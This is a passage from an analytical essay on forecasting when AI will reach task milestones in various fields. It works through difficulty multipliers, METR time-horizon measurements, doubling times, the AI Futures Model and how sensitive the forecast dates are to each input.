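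Borrowing a multiplier from a similar field is free and takes minutes, but even similar fields differ. *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 hours on WeirdML and GPT-5 at 14.5, roughly three and six times their respective horizons on METR's suite, which itself includes machine learning tasks. A forecaster who borrowed m = 1 for WeirdML would have predicted these horizons 6 to 10 months too late, assuming a four-month doubling time. With a less similar field, the error could be as large as the factor of 50 for computer use.

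Asking experts takes a few hours of each person's time. It is the only option that can account for facts about the field that no test has captured, and it is the right way to choose the milestone. But it is a weak way to get the multiplier, as the 80-fold difference between Lifland's and Jurkovic's required horizons showed.

A small test takes more work but gives a much better answer. Suppose a forecaster collects 20 contract tasks that take a lawyer about four hours each, and a current model completes half of them. Chance alone gives the log-odds a standard error of about 0.45. Dividing by a slope of 0.6 converts that to three quarters of a doubling, so the estimated horizon has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of two of the true one. An error of a factor of two moves the forecast date by four months. The test also measures the target field's horizon, h / m, directly, so the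 forecaster can calculate a date without knowing the current software horizon, which is now very uncertain.

Timing the lawyers would take 80 hours and may not be the best use of the money. METR (2026) found that 80% of single timed attempts were within about three times a task's true length, while 80% of researchers' estimates were within about four times. Over 20 tasks, most of that noise averages out with either method, and the small number of tasks causes far more of the remaining error. Having a lawyer estimate the lengths and spending the savings on more tasks would be better. Using 80 tasks instead of 20 would cut the error from a factor of 2 to about 1.4.

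Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the estimates share, like the underestimates in *FrontierFinance*. Timing people on a few of the tasks is a sensible precaution against large errors of this kind, and it also shows whether the tasks can be done at all.

| Option | Main cost | Likely error in the horizon | In months, at D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow from a measured field | Almost nothing | 3 to 6 times for a near neighbour, up to about 50 for a distant one | 6 to 10, up to 23 |
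| Ask experts | A few hours each | Often 10 times or more | 13 or more |
| Test a model on 20 tasks | Writing and marking the tasks, plus up to 80 hours of timed work | About 2 times | 4 |

The options can also be combined. Suppose the nearest measured field suggests m = 4 and the test gives 20, with an 80% chance that the first is right within a factor of ten and the same chance that the second is right within a factor of two. Weighting the logarithms of the two values by their precision gives a combined estimate of about 17. The test gets 92% of the weight, so the borrowed number has little effect once the test has been run.

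Most forecasters who need a date for a new field should therefore borrow a number for the first draft, then pay for a test if anything important depends on the answer. They should also run a few older models on the same tasks, which adds little to the cost because the tasks and their human times already exist. The results give a rough idea of whether the field is improving as fast as software. They also provide the data needed to use item response theory, which is a table like the one for models A, B and C, with several models' results in both fields.

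## How far do forecasts move when the multipliers change?

Forecast dates change much less than the multipliers behind them. The multiplier adds D × log2 m to the wait, so if the right multiplier is k times larger than the one a forecaster used, the date is wrong by

error = D × log2 k

This error does not depend on m, L or h. If the multiplier is too large by a factor of k instead of too small, the forecast is too late by the same number of months. The table gives the error in months for three doubling times mentioned earlier.

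| Doubling time | m wrong by 2 times | By 10 times | By 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (software, recent press figure) | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 7 months (software, 2019 to early 2025) | 7 | 23 | 47 |
| 20 months (Tesla's self-driving software) | 20 | 66 | 133 |

In a fast-moving field, a tenfold error in the multiplier can shift the forecast date by only a year. With a doubling time of seven months, an error of a factor of 3.3 shifts the date by a year, and with a doubling time of 20 months, a factor of 1.5 is enough.

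*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, but it finds that this error moves forecasts by no more than about a year because it shifts every horizon by the same proportion. The formula gives a similar figure. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 14 months at the reanalysis's own doubling time of 4.3 months.

### From a range of multipliers to a range of dates

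Most forecasters have a range of values for m. Suppose the median is 10, the 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, and D is four months. Each end of the interval is a factor of five from the median, or 2.3 doublings, so the 80% interval for the date runs from about nine months before the central forecast to about nine months after it.

The central forecast should use the median multiplier. If the logarithm of m is normally distributed with this interval, the ordinary mean of m is 22, and using it would make the central date more than four months too late.

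### Milestones that need several fields

Some milestones need AI to be good at several kinds of work. To handle a house sale from start to finish, for example, an AI would have to draft contracts, check accounts and fill in forms on websites. AI reaches that milestone only when it is good enough at all three, so the date depends on whichever takes longest.

Suppose each field has the multiplier just described, with a median of 10 and an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and the three errors are independent. Each field has an even chance of being ready by its median date, so the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. The error in each date has a standard deviation of 7.2 months, and the largest of three independent normal errors averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero. The milestone, which requires all three fields, therefore arrives on average about six months after the median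 date for one field.

| Fields needed | Average delay, independent errors | Average delay, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 8 months |

The errors in the three multipliers are probably correlated. A forecaster who underestimates how much vague instructions hurt models will set the multiplier too low in all three fields. An error in the software horizon moves all the dates together and does not add to this delay.

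### When growth speeds up or slows down

The sensitivity formula assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling is quicker than the last, a multiplier adds less time to the forecast, as it did in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. The next table uses the worked example again, with a software horizon of 16 hours, a 160-hour milestone and a first doubling that takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | Wait if m = 1 | m = 20 | m = 200 |
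|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 12 months | 22 months | 27 months |
| The same time | 13 months | 31 months | 44 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 15 months | 43 months | 74 months |

Raising m from 1 to 20 adds about 10 months in the top row, 17 in the middle row and 28 in the bottom row. Raising it from 20 to 200 adds another 5, 13 and 31 months, respectively.

The forecasts in the top row also have an upper limit of 40 months. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even infinitely many doublings fit within that time, so the milestone arrives by then however large the multiplier is. Nobody should take this limit literally, but it shows why forecasters who expect strong acceleration worry less about difficult fields.

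### The growth assumption in the AI Futures Model

The forecast in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) depends heavily on this choice. The AI Futures Project's model predicts the date of an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. It extends METR's trend until the horizon reaches the length the forecaster thinks such an AI would need. It also accounts for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI's own contribution to research, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Later stages forecast when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how quickly superintelligence might follow.

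The forecaster gives a range for each input. A Monte Carlo simulation then runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and the results form a distribution of dates.

One input is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which is the progress each doubling of the horizon requires as a multiple of what the previous doubling required. If the factor is below 1, doublings get easier, and the horizon eventually rises steeply towards infinity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this factor alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

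The growth factor describes how the difficulty of progress changes along the software trend, while a difficulty multiplier compares software with another field. No plausible multiplier could move a date by 21 years at current growth rates. With a doubling time of four months, a 21-year shift equals 63 doublings, which would require a multiplier of about nine billion billion.

The effect of the growth factor also depends on the other inputs. With Kokotajlo's settings, a purely exponential trend moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months as well, the date was 2030.

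The main argument for a factor below 1 is that some future AI should outperform people on tasks of every length. Its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. Kokotajlo accepts this argument but did not think the faster growth since 2024 was evidence for it. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where theory predicts no such acceleration. He thought a likelier cause was that companies had begun spending much more on reinforcement learning, and they couldn't keep increasing that spending at the same pace. In December 2025 he therefore expected growth to slow within a year or two. The press figure of 3.6 months per doubling suggests that it had not slowed by November 2026.

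Changing a model's structure can move its forecast even more than changing its inputs. With Lifland's central settings, the AI 2027 model forecasts a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its successor forecasts one in December 2031, about five years later. New parameter estimates account for only about one year of that difference. About two years come from a smaller effect of early AI assistance on research, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from counting the computing power that experiments need.

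Lifland then set his own median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, rather than the model's late 2030, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. That adjustment of a year and a half is larger than the effect of a tenfold error in m at a four-month doubling time.

### A model without time horizons

Kwa built METR's simpler model partly because he didn't think a forecast should depend so much on the growth factor. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, took about 15 hours to build and write up, and doesn't use time horizons at all. It tracks f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do:

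f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)))

C is computing power and S is the efficiency of AI software, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly further progress automates the rest. Software efficiency improves at the rate

(H / (1 − f))^a × C^b × S^(1 − d)

Here H is human labour, a and b are the returns to labour and computing power, and d is how fast improvements get harder to find. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, so when f is one half, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour.

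Several assumptions are deliberately cautious: AI never automates all the work, capability growth is not superexponential, and people can't make up for a slow task by doing more of another. The median simulation still passes 99% automation in 2032.

Kwa varied each parameter while drawing the others from their ranges. The date was delayed most by slower automation (a low v) and by improvements becoming harder more quickly (a high d). A d of 0.9 still gave 2034. Slow automation alone delayed the date to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation took more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. The other parameters had modest effects.

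In this model, a factor applied to E is the closest equivalent to a difficulty multiplier. The note puts growth in early 2026 at 5-fold a year for software efficiency and 2.6-fold for computing power, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and doubles every 3.2 months. At that rate, making E ten times larger would delay automation by about 11 months, which matches the sensitivity formula's result for a tenfold error in m. The delay would be longer if it extended past 2029, when the note assumes that computing power will grow more slowly.

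### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in a year. In an April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main causes were new models, a shorter doubling time (4 or 4.5 months instead of 5.5) and Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the required horizon.

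By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They moved away from time horizons because nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and because forecasters disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. The speed-up a company would need is easier to estimate. Raising Kokotajlo's requirement from a 20-fold speed-up to the full model's 32-fold delays his simple forecast by only three and a half months.

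Other inputs change that forecast more. Kokotajlo's central estimate was that AI already doubled programmers' speed, but he thought the true figure could be as low as 1.04 times. Starting from 1.04 adds 4.6 doublings, or 23 months, to the forecast.

The August medians for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo's 80% interval ended in April 2030 and Lifland's in October 2070. Lifland's 40-year tail probably comes from the possibility that growth slows sharply before the milestone, because no ordinary range for a multiplier produces a tail that long.

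The latest update came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

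Several methods gave different dates. Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. These dates span about 16 months, the same shift that a 16-fold error in a multiplier would cause at D = 4.

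The estimate behind the update depends on how hard the test tasks are assumed to be. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR recalculated Anthropic's acceleration under different assumptions and got values from 1.1 to 2.9 times, around a central estimate of 1.9. In the worked example, speeding up growth 1.1 times from the start would cut the 31-month wait to 28 months, and speeding it up 2.9 times would cut it to 11.

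Forecasts about other fields also depend on whether the acceleration carries over to them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress in other fields often cite obstacles, such as collecting data there, that the findings don't cover. In the worked example, the forecast stays at 31 months if only software's doubling time halves, but falls to 15 months if the target field speeds up too.

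### Errors in the software horizon

An error in h moves the date in the same way as an error in m. In a January 2026 account of the metric's limits, published by METR, Kwa puts the usual uncertainty in a horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, or four months either way at D = 4. For Claude Opus 4.5, the measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The two ends of that interval give dates 14 months apart. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, which changes the date by less than four months.

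Choices about the human times have smaller effects. Kwa thought that different reasonable conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, which would move a forecast date by more than 1.3 months. ErnestScribbler's treatment of failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, which would bring a date forward by one and a half to two months. A 2.3-fold systematic error would shift it by five months. Uncertainty about the human times made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider.

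METR's published intervals don't cover every modelling choice either. In March, METR thought that letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time was relatively unlikely to move results outside them. Nguyen and Fithian made that change in October, and some horizons for models in the 2- to 15-minute range did fall outside. Their correction changes the strongest models' horizons little, so it hardly affects a forecast that starts from today.

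An error in h cancels if the forecaster used h to calculate m. Suppose every software task is twice as long as METR thinks, so the true horizon is 32 hours instead of 16. If the forecaster got m = 20 by dividing 16 hours by a measured 48 minutes in the target field, the true multiplier is 40, so the target horizon is still 48 minutes and the forecast date doesn't change. If the 20 came from an expert's judgement, the error doesn't cancel, and the forecast is four months too late.

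An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the doubling time. Kokotajlo and ErnestScribbler suspect that METR timed more skilled people on its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings at four months each. If the people timed on the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on the one-hour tasks, the horizon rose to 16 hours by the slower group's standard. That is four doublings in a year, so the true doubling time is three months.

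Missing time measurements could cause a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's tasks, mostly the longer ones, have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. According to Kwa, his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates would distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

### Errors in the doubling time

An error in D affects every remaining doubling, so it shifts the forecast more when the milestone is further away. In the worked example, 7.6 doublings remain. Increasing D by 25% delays the milestone by the time 1.9 doublings take at the original D, which is the same delay as making the multiplier 3.8 times larger. If twice as many doublings remained, the same increase in D would have the effect of making the multiplier 14 times larger.

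In early 2025 the choice of doubling time was the most important one a forecaster had to make. METR's original study found a doubling every seven months since 2019 but noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an article on the January 2026 revision, that note suggested a doubling every three to five months but was based on only six data points. The 160-hour milestone with m = 20 was 11.9 doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 50 minutes. Reaching it would take 83 months at seven months per doubling and 48 months at four. The choice therefore moved the forecast by about three years, while a tenfold error in m moved it by one or two.

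### Cotra's missed forecast

Cotra's forecast of the longest software horizon at the end of 2026 went wrong mainly because its growth rate was too low. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Given a horizon of five hours in mid-January, her median implied that a model would reach 12 hours in about July. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, about five months earlier.

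She didn't put much weight on the 12-hour estimate, which had a very wide confidence interval. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. In March she revised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

Her range of 15 to 40 hours, which she meant to contain the answer 60% of the time, was too narrow from the beginning. It spans a factor of 2.7, and the measurement error in Opus 4.5's horizon alone would justify a 60% interval about that wide, even without uncertainty about growth.

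If the press figure of about 40 hours for recent models is right, the outcome is at the top of her January range, and her revised guess of 100 hours may be too high by a factor of 2.5 or more. Moving from 24 hours to 100 equals about eight months of growth at D = 4, a large revision after seven weeks. We can't tell from METR's old tasks which guess was closer.

Cotra also questioned whether very long tasks are as hard as their length suggests, since people nearly always divide up projects that take years but can rarely split a one-hour repair. In the extreme case, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage a software project of any size by splitting it up. Raising the required software horizon beyond 80 hours would then no longer delay the forecast. In the worked example, m = 20 makes the milestone as hard as 3,200 hours of software work, but the AI would only need a horizon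 of 80 hours, which is nine months away instead of 31 if a 50% horizon counts as reliable enough. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

### How to report sensitivity

The simplest way to report sensitivity is to change one input at a time and keep the others at their central values. This table does that for the worked example, whose central forecast is 31 months. The ranges are illustrative 80% intervals.

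| Input | Central value | Range | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty multiplier, m | 20 | 4 to 100 | 21 to 40 |
| Doubling time, D | 4 months | 3 to 5.3 months | 23 to 41 |
| Software horizon, h | 16 hours | 32 to 8 hours | 27 to 35 |
| Threshold length, L | 160 hours | 80 to 320 hours | 27 to 35 |

Here the multiplier and the doubling time affect the forecast about equally, and each affects it more than twice as much as either of the other two inputs. A reader who disagrees with one input can see roughly how much changing it would move the forecast.

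The table doesn't show the overall uncertainty in the date. The wait is 10 months if all four inputs take their most favourable values and 64 months if they all take their least favourable, but all four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. A joint simulation like the AI Futures Model's accounts for this by varying all the inputs at once. If the errors in the four inputs are independent and their logarithms are normally distributed, the 80% interval for the wait is 18 to 46 months.

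In the simulation, knowing m exactly would narrow the interval from 28 months to 21, and knowing D exactly would narrow it to 22. More research on m is the better choice because a test in the target field can improve the estimate of m, whereas the future doubling time stays uncertain no matter how precisely we measure past progress.

Related inputs should be drawn together. For example, if m was calculated by dividing h by a measured target horizon, a high draw for h should come with a high draw for m. Drawing them independently would make the interval too wide.

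Many readers want to know only whether the milestone will arrive before some deadline. For them, the most useful number is the multiplier at which the answer changes. With a deadline T months away, it is

m at the deadline = (h / L) × 2^(T / D)

In the worked example, a two-year deadline gives a critical multiplier of (16 / 160) × 2^6, or 6.4, and the milestone arrives in time only if m is below that. If m has a median of 20 and an 80% interval from 4 to 100, the chance of arriving in time is about 18%. Extending the deadline to three years raises the critical multiplier to 51 and the chance to 77%.

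With this form, forecasters often don't need a precise multiplier. Most measured multipliers outside computer use are below 5, and the one for computer use is about 50. Forecasters can expect the milestone within two years if contract work resembles the group below 5, or in about three years if it resembles computer use.

The critical multiplier is sensitive to the doubling time, so a forecaster should report it for more than one doubling time. If the doubling time in software is three months instead of four, the critical multiplier for the two-year deadline rises from 6.4 to 26, and a field with m = 20 meets the deadline.
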